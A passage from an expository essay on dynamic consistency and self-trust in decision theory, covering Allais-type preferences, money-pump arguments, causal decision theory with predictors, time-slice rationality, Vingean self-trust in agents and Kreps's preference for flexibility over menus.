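On Machina's view, Frieda would therefore still count the 89 per cent risk of nothing, although it has passed. She values gambling now at 1.04, the value of the whole long shot at five million, and taking the million at 0.88, the value of the whole long shot at one million. She gambles, as she planned. In the other problem, she still counts the 89 per cent chance of a million that she had at the start, and she takes the sure million, as she planned. She is dynamically consistent in both problems, but she makes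 opposite choices between the same two remaining options.

Machina defends this with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

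The mother is clearly being reasonable, but her case may not support Frieda's. The toss made the division fair, and the division is still fair after Benjamin has lost. But Frieda cares only about money, and it is harder to say what the losing tickets still contribute once she knows she doesn't hold one. She also needs to know how far back to look. If she took a large financial risk last year, Machina's approach requires some reason to leave it out of today's lottery.

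A defender of Hammond could fit the mother into his theory by describing her outcomes more fully, so that "Abigail has the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail has the treat". *Consequentialism in dynamic games* makes a similar move for someone who cares what another player would have done at points the game never reached. That person is a consequentialist if those unperformed actions count as part of the consequences. But the more an agent may include in her outcomes, the less Hammond's condition excludes. Thoma adds that one can always imagine an agent who cares only about the money and still has Allais's preferences.

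### What has to give

Etchart-Vincent states the conflict as a theorem about consequentialist agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who reduce compound lotteries, meaning that they treat a lottery in stages as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall probabilities. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if she satisfies the independence axiom. An agent who violates independence can keep consequentialism and accept inconsistency, as a sophisticated chooser does. She can also give up consequentialism, like Machina's Frieda or a resolute chooser, or stop reducing compound lotteries.

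If Frieda stops reducing two-stage gambles to single draws, she works backwards from the second stage. She values that stage at 10 if she will take the million and at 9.45 if she will gamble, and only then allows for the 11 per cent chance of reaching it. So she prefers in advance to take the million, and later she does. But she still prefers the long shot at five million when there is a single draw, so splitting the draw into two stages changes her choice even though the probabilities and prizes stay the same.

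Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, describe a related trade-off for agents who consume over time. In general, the standard models cannot combine all three of time consistency, indifference to when a risk resolves, and a separation between a person's attitudes to risk and to time.

Paolo Ghirardato proved a corresponding result about belief in 2002. His agent has preferences before and after learning each event. She is dynamically consistent, and she is also a consequentialist, meaning that once she has learned *E* she disregards what would have happened if *E* had not occurred. Given some standard background conditions, she must maximise expected utility with respect to some probabilities and update those probabilities by conditioning.

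The walker's cloudy mornings show why updating has to take this form. Suppose she maximises expected utility at both times, and someone offers her a bet for cloudy days that adds *x* to her utility if there is a storm and subtracts *y* if there isn't. At the hut she wants the bet when 0.30*x* is greater than 0.10*y*. At the pass she wants it when her new probability of a storm times *x* is greater than her new probability of no storm times *y*. These answers agree for every *x* and *y* only if she now thinks a storm is three times as likely as no storm. Since she now gives no weight to clear mornings, her probability of a storm must be 0.75, as conditioning requires.

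Some economists want to allow for agents who know too little about an event to assign it a single probability, and results like Ghirardato's seem to count against this view. Hill replies in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that such arguments rest on the assumption that the relevant contingencies are the objective ways the uncertainty might resolve. Without that assumption, Hill argues, the conflict with dynamic consistency doesn't follow.

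### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

When a predictor is involved, an agent can find that she wouldn't carry out the best plan, even if her utilities are stable and she learns nothing new. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the philosopher Schwarz examines this problem for causal decision theory (CDT), which values an option by what it would cause and ignores what it would merely indicate.

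His main example adapts a puzzle by Arif Ahmed, which Schwarz works through in an earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. An agent may take one box or two. A reliable predictor has already put $100 in the first box if he expected her to take only that one. The second box is always empty. Before she looks inside, she must bet on whether he predicted her correctly. Betting that he did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

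| Plan | If he predicted one box | If he predicted two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Her choice cannot affect the prediction, so under CDT she compares the plans separately for each possible prediction. In each case, taking two boxes and betting against the predictor beats taking one and betting on him, and taking one box and betting against him beats taking two and betting on him. If she were choosing a whole plan, she would therefore never bet on the predictor. But once she has taken one box or two, she trusts that he foresaw it, so she bets on him.

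But neither plan that includes betting against the predictor is stable. If she intends to take one box, she expects the prediction to be "one", and then taking two looks better. If she intends to take two, taking one looks better. Schwarz therefore lets her decide by tossing a fair coin whose result the predictor cannot foresee. The only plan she can now settle on is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If she makes the choices one at a time, she can take one box, bet that he was right, and expect $125.

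The agent does better without control over both choices. If she could make both choices at once, she could not firmly intend to take one box, so the predictor would be less likely to have filled it. Schwarz thinks that if she could bind her later choice, she should not do so.

Schwarz distinguishes several principles that people might mean by dynamic consistency. They differ in whether one judges a plan as a possible choice, by its expected utility or by whether the agent can carry it out. On every form of CDT he considers, an agent can choose an option only if it is stable, meaning it still has the highest expected utility assuming she chooses it. A permissive version allows any stable option, but he favours a stricter version that allows only the best of them.

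| If a plan... | then... | Result in CDT |
|---|---|---|
| is one the agent could rationally choose as a whole | she could rationally choose each of its acts in turn | Fails on the strict version |
| has the highest expected utility | each act has the highest expected utility after the earlier acts | Fails |
| is one she could rationally choose at the start | she could still rationally choose the rest of it after doing the first part | Holds on the permissive version, fails on the strict one |
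| has the highest expected utility given that she follows it | each act does too, on the same assumption | Holds under two further conditions |

Judging plans by expected utility alone goes wrong because an agent's beliefs about what she will do can make a plan look better than it is. For example, taking two boxes and betting against the predictor looks excellent to someone who expects to take one box, but after she takes two, she no longer expects to win the bet.

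The most common formulation requires that an agent who has carried out part of a plan could still choose the rest. Schwarz shows that this can fail on the strict version, using a case in which a predictor has guessed which of two buttons an agent will press. If he expected her to press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If he expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start only pressing both is stable, because an agent who intends to press just the first would do better by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes stable. It pays $12, so she abandons the plan.

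The principle in the last row assumes throughout that the agent will follow her plan. Schwarz's proof requires her to know what she would do later after each act she might perform now, including acts she won't perform. This is a demanding form of action foresight, and he doesn't think agents have it in general, since a later self might face a tie between options. His other condition links her expectation of following the plan to what she supposes would happen if she took its first step.

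In the comments on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow offered a harder case. An agent picks one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next. The predictor has left the box he expects her to end up with empty, put $100 in the one after it and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one. At the second stage, exchanging always looks $40 better than keeping. But in advance no plan to exchange makes sense, because she could save $60 by first picking the box she plans to end up with. Schwarz replied that an agent facing this problem must remain undecided about which plan to adopt, but he agreed that the case was worrying if the predictor can foresee how her indecision ends.

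Schwarz thinks the failures show that choosing a plan presupposes control that an agent choosing step by step lacks. The agent with the boxes can even have self-trust. On the strict version, she knows that she will take one box, and given that choice, she would lose money by changing her later bet. When she compares whole plans, she rejects the pair of choices she actually makes, but she would not change the later one.

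### The exploitation argument

No predictor has shaped Frieda's options, and it is easier to argue that her inconsistency harms her. An exploiter could start by giving her the long shot at one million. She pays him $100 to exchange it for the long shot at five million. If her ticket turns out to be above 89, she pays another $100 to exchange the gamble for a sure million. She then has the million her original lottery would have given her, minus $200. If her ticket is among the first 89, she gets nothing under either lottery and has lost $100.

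This works only on a naive Frieda, since a sophisticated one would foresee the second exchange and refuse the first. A stronger argument uses her foresight against her by selling her a lock, again in the problem where tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing:

1. In advance, Frieda prefers to gamble if her ticket is above 89. On learning that it is, she prefers to take the million.
2. At each time, she acts on the preferences she has then.
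3. She foresees her later choice, so she pays $100 in advance for a lock that will make her gamble.
4. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends with $100 less than if she had refused the lock and gambled anyway.
5. Refusing the lock and gambling anyway was open to her.
6. It is irrational to follow a course that one can foresee will leave one worse off, whatever happens, than another course open to one.

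According to the argument, her preferences are irrational because they led her into this. An agent who meets the proof's assumptions never has the reversal in the first premise, so nobody can exploit her this way.

Thoma explains that critics have rejected different premises of the argument. Teddy Seidenfeld rejects the fifth premise because, if Frieda knows that she would take the million, refusing the lock and then gambling isn't really available to her. McClennen agrees that paying for the lock would be irrational but rejects the second premise, since a resolute Frieda would gamble without it.

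Thoma thinks the answer depends on what Frieda ultimately cares about. She may want to be safe from the risk of getting nothing for its own sake. If so, the announcement that her ticket is above 89 lets her choose complete safety, and choosing it serves her ends. She may lose $100, but money isn't all she wants, so the loss doesn't prove her irrational. Or she may care only about the money she ends up with, and her attitude to risk may be just a way of pursuing it. Then a sure loss does count against her, but she doesn't have to treat the second stage as a new problem. She can gamble because that completes the plan she judged best. On either view, the argument doesn't show that she must have the preferences of an expected utility maximiser.

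Both views have difficulties. Thoma accepts that if attitudes to risk are ends in themselves, one can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty as requirements for serving one's ends. If only outcomes matter, Frieda still has to carry out a plan at a moment when, considering only what lies ahead, she would prefer the million.

### What an agent owes its earlier self

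Some philosophers reject the sixth premise because they think only single decisions can be irrational. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, holds that requirements of rationality apply to a person at one time, or "time-slice", which corresponds to an agent-moment. What it is rational for someone to do depends on her present state of mind, whatever her past or future selves do.

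Hedden supports this with an account of options. He argues that an option must be something a person can do and believes she can do, and that her beliefs and desires must settle which options she has. Only the decisions she can make now satisfy all three conditions. Frieda can decide now whether to buy the lock, but if she expects her later self to take the million, she can't decide now that her later self will gamble. The better sequence was therefore not one of her options, and she can't be at fault for not choosing it.

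Hedden calls a sequence of actions tragic if, at every time, the agent prefers some other sequence that was possible for her. Paying for the lock and then gambling is tragic, since she would always prefer to gamble without having paid. Philosophers have used such sequences to argue against many kinds of preference and to argue that people should defer to the beliefs they expect to hold later. Hedden thinks all these arguments fail because they treat a sequence as if someone had chosen it.

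This may seem to excuse too much. Hedden considers a professor invited to write an article. She would do best to accept and write it, but she believes that if she accepts she will procrastinate and never finish, which is the worst outcome. Hedden says she should decline. She may still be open to criticism for lacking the ability to control her future selves, for past weakness that gave her reason to doubt herself, or for doubting herself on poor evidence. Hedden thinks nobody can fault her if her evidence was good but misleading and she did nothing irrational to bring it about.

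In a blog post, DiGiovanni applies the view to dynamic consistency by treating a person at different times as different decision-makers, who may need to coordinate as separate people might. Their decisions can together lead to a guaranteed loss even though none of them controlled the whole sequence. Schwarz makes a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

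One could object that, unlike the two prisoners, a person and her later self usually want the same things. DiGiovanni replies that they have different evidence and that neither's point of view has priority. But different evidence can't by itself explain Frieda's inconsistency, because an agent who maximises expected utility and conditions on new evidence stays consistent. Frieda disagrees with her later self because of how she treats risk. If that treatment is reasonable, the time-slice view can explain why neither self is at fault, but it doesn't show that the treatment is reasonable.

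Another objection is that every action takes some time, so nobody could act rationally without following through on earlier intentions. DiGiovanni answers that in most ordinary cases, either nothing relevant has changed by the time the person acts, or forming the intention already settled what she would do. When she has new evidence and a real choice, he thinks her earlier intention obliges her no more than one person's support for a social norm obliges everyone else.

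The sense that some sequences of choices are foolish is harder to dismiss. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (Doody 2019) describes someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. Each trade might suit what she wants at the time, yet she seems to have done something irrational.

Doody compares two game shows. In one, a contestant who slightly prefers a beach holiday puts a $50 voucher in the box that contains it. A moment later she decides she would rather go skiing, takes the other box and loses the voucher. In the other, a contestant puts the voucher in the box that probably contains the holiday she wants, learns that a die roll has put the holiday in the other box, and also loses $50. The first contestant's placement of the voucher was reasonable as long as she thought her preference was at least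 as likely as not to last, even though most people would call only her irrational.

Doody suggests that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. The contestant who changed her mind could have hidden the change by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, while the unlucky one had nothing similar to hide. If people care about such stories, then the first contestant neglected a desire she had at the moment of choice, and a time-slice theorist can criticise her for that. The explanation works less well for someone who cares only about money. Doody replies that intuitions about such people aren't fully reliable, but his opponents can still choose to trust those intuitions.

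The time-slice view also allows an agent to care about her past. Doody notes that a rule to follow the plans she made yesterday depends on facts she may have forgotten, whereas a rule to follow the plans she now believes she made depends only on her present state of mind. Machina's Frieda could likewise gamble because she now remembers the risk she ran and still cares about it. Hedden could accept Frieda's choice without thinking she owed it to her earlier self.

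The view also allows the earlier self to act on the disagreement. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who really can bind her later self may have good reason to do so. Before the draw, Frieda can know that her later choice will be rational by the time-slice view's standards and still prefer to change it. She lacks self-trust because she wants a different choice, even if she finds no fault with her later self.

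## Self-trust: endorsing a later choice without predicting it

Frieda knows that she will take the million, and she would pay to stop herself. Her self-trust is easy to test because she can name the action she disapproves of. An agent whose later choice depends on thinking she hasn't done yet can't name that choice in advance, but she can still ask whether she would rather choose now.

### What it means to leave a choice alone

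The provisional definition of self-trust comes from Demski and colleagues: the earlier agent-moment doesn't prefer to make any of a stated set of modifications to the later one. Call this set *M*. Let *V*(leave) be the value that the earlier agent-moment now puts on leaving the later one as it is, and *V*(*m*) the value it puts on making a modification *m*. The earlier agent-moment has self-trust relative to *M* if

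*V*(leave) ≥ *V*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*.

The earlier agent-moment uses its own probabilities and utilities to compare leaving the later choice alone with changing it. If it is indifferent between the two, it still counts as trusting the later choice.

Adding modifications to *M* can only make self-trust harder to achieve. A chess player who would refuse to write down her twentieth move before the game might still accept a good night's sleep, or a pill that let her see two moves further ahead. If so, she trusts her later self relative to a set of moves written in advance, but not relative to a set that includes the pill. Saying that she "trusts herself" is therefore ambiguous unless the set is specified.

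Researchers have considered very different sets of self-modifications. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), the agent can replace its entire policy, because worst-case results for an agent with unlimited powers also hold for one that can change less. Demski and colleagues consider modifications that always work and force particular actions in particular situations. Their agent can't make a change that depends on its current policy, such as "whatever you were going to do, do the opposite". According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a progress note from January 2026, a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

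A modification should also matter to the agent only through what it changes. An agent that simply hated being modified would pass the test however badly it expected its later self to choose. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) points out that a utility function could easily prevent dangerous self-modifications by penalizing all of them, but this would also rule out useful ones, such as a change that saves computing time and leaves behaviour almost the same. The paper therefore assumes that utility doesn't depend on modifications. Demski and colleagues meet the requirement by pairing each modifying action with a pretend version. They compare a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron to one that goes through the same motions and changes nothing.

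### The Vingean principle

Demski and colleagues credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an account of trust must allow that the trusting agent can't predict what the trusted agent will do, so trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about what the trusted agent is like.

The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves.

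Vinge's Principle applies whenever predicting a choice would take more thinking than the agent can do beforehand, even if the choice is predictable in theory. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected, correctly, that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its computations on paper. But she would be doing the program's work herself and would need far longer than the game lasts.

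Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* says the programmers still had a well-justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and going about it effectively, which they reached by reasoning about how it searched game trees. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that people can predict the consequences of such moves better than the moves themselves. Someone who watches Deep Blue play a beginner can be nearly certain who will win without being able to name its next move.

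The programmers trusted Deep Blue because of what they knew about its aim and method, not because its moves were hard to predict. A player who chooses her moves by rolling dice is also hard to predict, and nobody should want her to take over a good position.

The same reasoning applies within a single agent. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She wouldn't if she expected her thoughts to aim at losing, but she can't predict exactly what they will be. Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that people still have some knowledge of their future actions, such as that they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall.

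An agent that endorses a later self's choice without predicting it is approving any choice that self might make, so it can't check the choices one at a time. Arbital's rule is that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, so that the argument is about "whatever action it takes" and never about a named action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that it is harder for an agent to affirm every judgement its successor might make than to approve a particular one. For agents that trust only what they can prove, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this broader approval, because it limits what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs.

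### Two boxes and a long calculation

In an invented example, a woman faces a red box and a blue box one morning. One contains a prize worth 10 to her and the other is empty. The prize is in the red box if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is even, and in the blue box if it is odd. She can't work out the digit now, but she will have a computer this evening. She can wait and choose then, or she can fix her choice now by giving a friend a note that names a box.

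In the morning she gives each box a probability of one half, so naming either one is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Let *r* be the probability, as she now sees it, that her later self will open the box with the prize. Leaving the choice is worth

*r* × 10 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 10*r*.

She therefore has self-trust, relative to the two possible notes, if and only if *r* is at least 0.5.

Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will miscount and read off the wrong digit. The wrong digit would still lead her to the prize half the time, so *r* is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and leaving the choice to her later self is worth 9. She should refuse to write a note, even though she thinks she is equally likely to open either box.

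Careless errors like this cannot push *r* below one half. Even if she were sure to miscount, she would do as well as by guessing, and would gain nothing from a note. She lacks self-trust only if she expects to go wrong systematically. For example, she might believe there is a 70 per cent chance that she will get the digit right but mix up the colours. If she makes no other mistakes, *r* is 0.3. Leaving the choice until later is then worth only 3, so it is better to pick a box blindly now.

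These results depend on *M*. Suppose the friend will also accept a note that says "open the box I don't choose". When *r* is 0.3, that note is worth 7, more than a note that names a box. Or suppose *r* is 0.9 and the friend offers to check her work, which would raise *r* to 0.99. She would accept, because leaving the choice to her later self is worth 9.9 with the check. She has self-trust relative to the two notes that name a box, but not relative to a set that includes the check.

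The later self's goals matter as much as her arithmetic. Suppose the woman will identify the right box with a probability of 0.9, but by evening she will have come to disapprove of prizes and will want the empty box. She will then use her calculation to avoid the prize, so leaving the choice to her later self is worth only 1. It would be worth 4 if she were right only 60 per cent of the time, because an opposed later self does more damage the better she is at the task. If her later self just likes red and always opens the red box, leaving the choice to her is worth 5, so the woman is indifferent and still counts as having self-trust.

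Whether she has self-trust can also depend on how much writing a note or doing the evening's work lowers her payoff, even if her opinion of her later self stays the same. If writing a note lowers her payoff by *c*, naming a box is worth 5 − *c*, and she has self-trust when *r* is at least 0.5 − *c*/10. If only the evening's work lowers her payoff, by *k*, *r* has to be at least 0.5 + *k*/10.

Finally, the woman may already know something about the digit. If she gives the likelier box a probability of *p*, naming it is worth 10*p*, so *r* must be at least *p*. Suppose a friend with a good memory tells her that the digit is even, so she gives the red box a probability of 0.95. She should write "red" if her later self will ignore this and go by a computer result that is right 90 per cent of the time. A note would gain nothing if her later self will weigh both pieces of evidence properly, because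 she will then open the red box whatever the computer shows.

| Later self | Leaving the choice | Naming a box now | Self-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Right with probability 0.3 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Right with probability 0.3, and a note costs 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Identifies the box with probability 0.9, but wants the empty one | 1 | 5 | No |
| Right with probability 0.9, but the work costs 5 | 4 | 5 | No |
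| Right with probability 0.9, but ignores good evidence for red | 9 | 9.5 | No |

The woman needs some idea of how good her later action will be, even if she doesn't know what it will be. Demski and colleagues admit that one of their theorems makes a strong assumption about this. Its agent need not know what it will choose, but must either know exactly how much the choice will be worth or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note on their proof, argues that an error in this estimate carries over to the conclusion without growing. The woman with the boxes has an easier task, because she only has to know which side of 0.5 her *r* is on. If she thinks it is 0.9, she can be wrong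 by as much as 0.4 and still be right to leave the choice.

### When one notion implies the other

Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it. We would test for self-trust by asking instead whether, when she makes the plan, she wants to stop herself from abandoning it.

Dynamic consistency compares two rankings, one the agent has now and one she will have later. Self-trust uses only her present ranking, together with a forecast of how well her later self will choose. Under some strong assumptions, dynamic consistency guarantees self-trust. Suppose that

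- the agent is logically omniscient and knows her whole decision tree;
- she knows that in each situation her later self will choose the option she then ranks highest;
- each modification in *M* only replaces her later action in one situation with another available action.

Now suppose that in situation *E* her later self will choose *a*, and a modification would make her choose *b* instead. Since the agent is logically omniscient, she knows this. So for her, leaving the choice alone is the same as adopting a plan that prescribes *a* in *E*, and making the modification is the same as adopting an otherwise identical plan that prescribes *b*. If she now preferred the plan with *b*, then by dynamic consistency she would also prefer it on learning *E*. But her later self ranks *a* highest, so she doesn't prefer the modification.

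The proof relies on logical omniscience to make "leave it to my later self" equivalent to one of the plans in the agent's table. The woman with the boxes can't equate it with "open red" or "open blue", so she can't work out what leaving the choice is worth from her ranking of those two plans. An incomplete tree causes a similar problem. If Odysseus's tree has no branch for the Sirens' song, his ranking of plans doesn't cover what he should want his later self to do when he hears it.

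Without these assumptions, an agent can be dynamically consistent and still lack self-trust. Take the walker with her original utilities, who ranks turning back above crossing under cloud, both at the hut and at the pass. Add an invented detail: in the thin air she sometimes gets the sum wrong, and under cloud there is a 20 per cent chance that she will cross by mistake. Crossing under cloud is worth 15 less than turning back, so the possibility of a mistake lowers the value of her day from 66 to

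66 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 64.8.

She would accept a companion's offer to hold her to turning back under cloud. Her two rankings agree, but she expects to act against both.

This example treats a preference as what the walker's probabilities and utilities imply, whether or not she acts on it. An economist who infers preferences from choices would call her dynamically inconsistent because she planned to turn back and then crossed, but couldn't tell under that definition whether she changed her mind or failed to act on her preference.

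The walker can accept less error from her later self than the woman with the boxes can. The walker can do the calculation at the hut, so any chance that she will later get it wrong is a reason to decide there what she will do if there is cloud. The woman can't do her calculation in the morning, so she will accept a later self who is wrong almost half the time. In general, the more an agent can work out in advance, the more reliable her later self has to be for her to leave the choice until then.

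An agent can also have self-trust when her rankings disagree. The resolute chooser who waits for the 15 despite preferring the 10 was an example, but there the two selves wanted different things. They can disagree even if they want the same thing. Return to the boxes, and suppose that the woman has only a vague hint that the digit is even, so she gives red a probability of 0.6. She provisionally plans to open the red box, which is worth 6 to her, while blue is worth 4. Her computer result will still be right 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it will point to blue is

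0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42,

and if it does, she will drop her plan and prefer blue. But she has no wish to hold herself to red, because leaving the choice is worth 9. She trusts her later self partly because that self may abandon the plan.

Alignment Forum calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, when offered the chance to commit early, it would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. In the terms used here, such an agent lacks self-trust relative to a set of commitments to single actions. By this definition, the walker who gets her sums wrong is dynamically inconsistent, but the woman who may drop her plan to open the red box is not.

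### Is a calculation just another observation?

One could object that the woman who may switch to blue isn't really inconsistent, because her decision tree is missing a branch. She should treat the computer's result like the sky at the pass. Her plans would then say what to do after each result:

| Plan | Expected utility in the morning |
|---|---|
| Open the box the computer points to | 9 |
| Open red whatever it shows | 6 |
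| Open blue whatever it shows | 4 |
| Open the other box | 1 |

In the morning she ranks following the computer first. If it points to blue, conditioning raises the probability that the prize is there to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Blue is then worth about 8.6 and red about 1.4, so she still wants to follow the computer. Even the identity behind the consistency proof holds. The plans "follow the computer" and "open red" differ only if the computer points to blue, and

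9 − 6 = 0.42 × (8.57 − 1.43), apart from rounding.

If this description of her is right, she is dynamically consistent after all, and self-trust without predicting one's action is just a plan to use evidence.

If the agent is logically omniscient, the 0.6 and the 0.4 can't reflect uncertainty about the result of a calculation, because she already gives "even" a probability of one or zero.

Such an agent would also decide differently. If the digit is even, naming the red box is worth 10 to her, while leaving the choice to someone who might misread a screen is worth 9, so she would hand in the note. The woman in the example isn't logically omniscient, so she is right to keep the choice open. Schwarz makes the usual assumptions explicit by limiting his discussion of dynamic consistency to ideally rational agents who have stable basic desires and learn nothing relevant about the world between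 choices. The woman's desires are stable, but she isn't ideally rational in this sense.

A defender of the objection can answer that she needn't apply the theory to all of mathematics. She can treat "even" and "odd" as two possible states of the world, ignore their connections to the rest of arithmetic, and treat the computer as an instrument like a thermometer. The value of 10*r* was calculated this way. The method works for the boxes because she can list the possible results in advance and give each a probability.

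Most thinking, however, changes a person's beliefs in ways she can't fully list beforehand. A chess player who thinks for another minute may notice a threat, change her mind about a pawn and lose confidence in her earlier analysis. Demski and colleagues argue that what a limited agent knows can't be summed up as a set of propositions, because it also depends on which inferences the agent has drawn from them. They therefore replace "observation" with a full list of the agent's beliefs. In the theory of limited reasoning that they use, the agent has assigned probabilities to only a finite number of statements at any time, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements. The agent therefore has no probability for the list that she would have to treat as her next observation.

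Demski and colleagues report that Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work, has proposed a way around this by adding rules for how an agent should extend her probabilities to these very long statements. Changes from thinking can then count as conditioning on an observation again. Demski and colleagues say further problems remain even with these rules.

So the objection succeeds for a single calculation whose inner steps the agent can ignore. To hold in general, it needs an account of how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as she thinks. A theory extended in this way might one day treat self-trust as a case of dynamic consistency, but the ordinary theory can't, because it assumes that agents have already done all their thinking.

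### Reliability, belief trust and self-endorsement

The woman's *r* measures how reliable she expects her later self to be, which is different from self-trust. She can leave the choice to an unreliable later self because a note is too much trouble, or take it away from a reliable one who wants the wrong thing. She can also be mistaken about *r*.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes an example, "sink or swim," in which an agent underestimates itself. The agent is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. It isn't certain that it will choose to swim after jumping in, so it may never jump and never find out that it would have swum. Wyeth uses "self-trust" for the belief this agent lacks, that it will act according to its own policy. That belief is a prediction about oneself, whereas self-trust in Demski and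 colleagues' sense is a preference about whether to interfere. The two are connected because an agent that doubted it would swim would welcome a device that forced it to.

An agent's unwillingness to modify itself also doesn't show that it chooses well. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who uses an agent's original source code to predict whether it would pay. The agent follows causal decision theory and could bind itself now to refuse all such demands. But modifying itself wouldn't change what its original code was, so it sees no benefit and stays as it is, even if it gets the chance before the blackmailer has seen the code. The agent has self-trust relative to this modification, but the blackmailer can still exploit it.

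Belief trust concerns what an agent should think now, given what she expects to think later. Suppose the woman with the boxes knows that she will be completely certain of whatever the computer shows, although it will mislead her one time in ten. If she learned in the morning that she would end the day certain of blue, she should not become certain of blue herself. She doesn't fully trust her later beliefs, but she is happy to let her later self choose, because she would open the same box if she were well calibrated. The later self who wants the empty box is the opposite case. In the morning, the woman could safely adopt that self's beliefs about where the prize is, but she should not let that self choose.

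Self-endorsement concerns a whole decision theory. An agent's theory is self-endorsing if the agent would keep it when offered any other. The woman who mixes up colours may be convinced that she should maximise expected utility, and no other theory would help her remember which colour goes with which digit. Her theory can be self-endorsing even though she doesn't trust herself with tonight's choice. Conversely, a follower of causal decision theory might be happy to leave the boxes to her later self and still wish, before she meets someone who predicts her choices, that she followed a different theory. She trusts herself with one choice, but to endorse her theory she would have to be content with what it recommends in every situation she might face.

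## Leaving options open or removing them

The woman with the boxes kept both available until the evening by refusing to write a note. Economists study this kind of decision as a choice between menus, or sets of options. The agent picks a menu now and one item from it later. Writing "red" on the note amounts to picking a menu that contains only the red box.

An agent can rank menus without knowing what she will pick from them, so her ranking shows how she expects the later choice to go. If she values a menu more than any single item on it, she expects to make good use of the choice. If she prefers a shorter menu, she may distrust her later self, or she may expect the extra options to bother her even if she turns them down.

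### A preference for flexibility

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, imagine someone choosing now which menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. If she knew what she would prefer that night, she would value each menu by its best dish, and a menu of fish and steak would be no better than a menu with only her preferred dish. So if she strictly prefers the full menu to fish alone and to steak alone, she is unsure which she will want.

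Suppose a diner is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or steak. The dish she is in the mood for will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A menu with only fish or only steak is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. If both are available, she will order the one she wants and get 10. When she books the table, she can't say what she will eat, but she would give up as much as 3 to keep both dishes available.

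Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when a ranking of menus can be explained by uncertainty about future tastes. For a finite number of options, his conditions are:

- The agent can compare any two menus, and her ranking is transitive.
- Adding items to a menu never makes it worse.
- If adding some items to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu gains her nothing either.

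The last condition implies that if soup is no use to her when fish and steak are available, it is still no use when the restaurant also offers a pie.

An agent meets these conditions if and only if there is a list of tastes *S*, and a utility *U*(*b*, *s*) for each item *b* under each taste *s*, such that she ranks every menu *x* by

*V*(*x*) = Σ max *U*(*b*, *s*),

where the maximum is over the items on the menu and the sum is over the tastes in *S*. In other words, she takes the best item on the menu for each taste and adds up the results. The formula has no separate probabilities because *U* already includes them. In the dinner example, each mood has a probability of one half, so the dishes enter the sum as 5 and 2 instead of 10 and 4.

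Kreps starts from the agent's ranking of menus and proves that she acts as if she had a list of tastes in mind. He doesn't assume that she has one.

### Which tastes does she expect?

Different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues consider an agent who chooses among menus of up to three dishes and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. One list that fits her ranking has three tastes, each valuing a different dish at 2 and the other two at 1. If a menu's worth is the sum of its best dish's value under each taste, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. Another list has three tastes that value the dishes at 2, 1 and 0, with each dish first under one taste, second under another and last under the third. The menus are then worth 3, 5 and 6. Both lists rank longer menus higher, so we can't tell from her ranking which one describes her.

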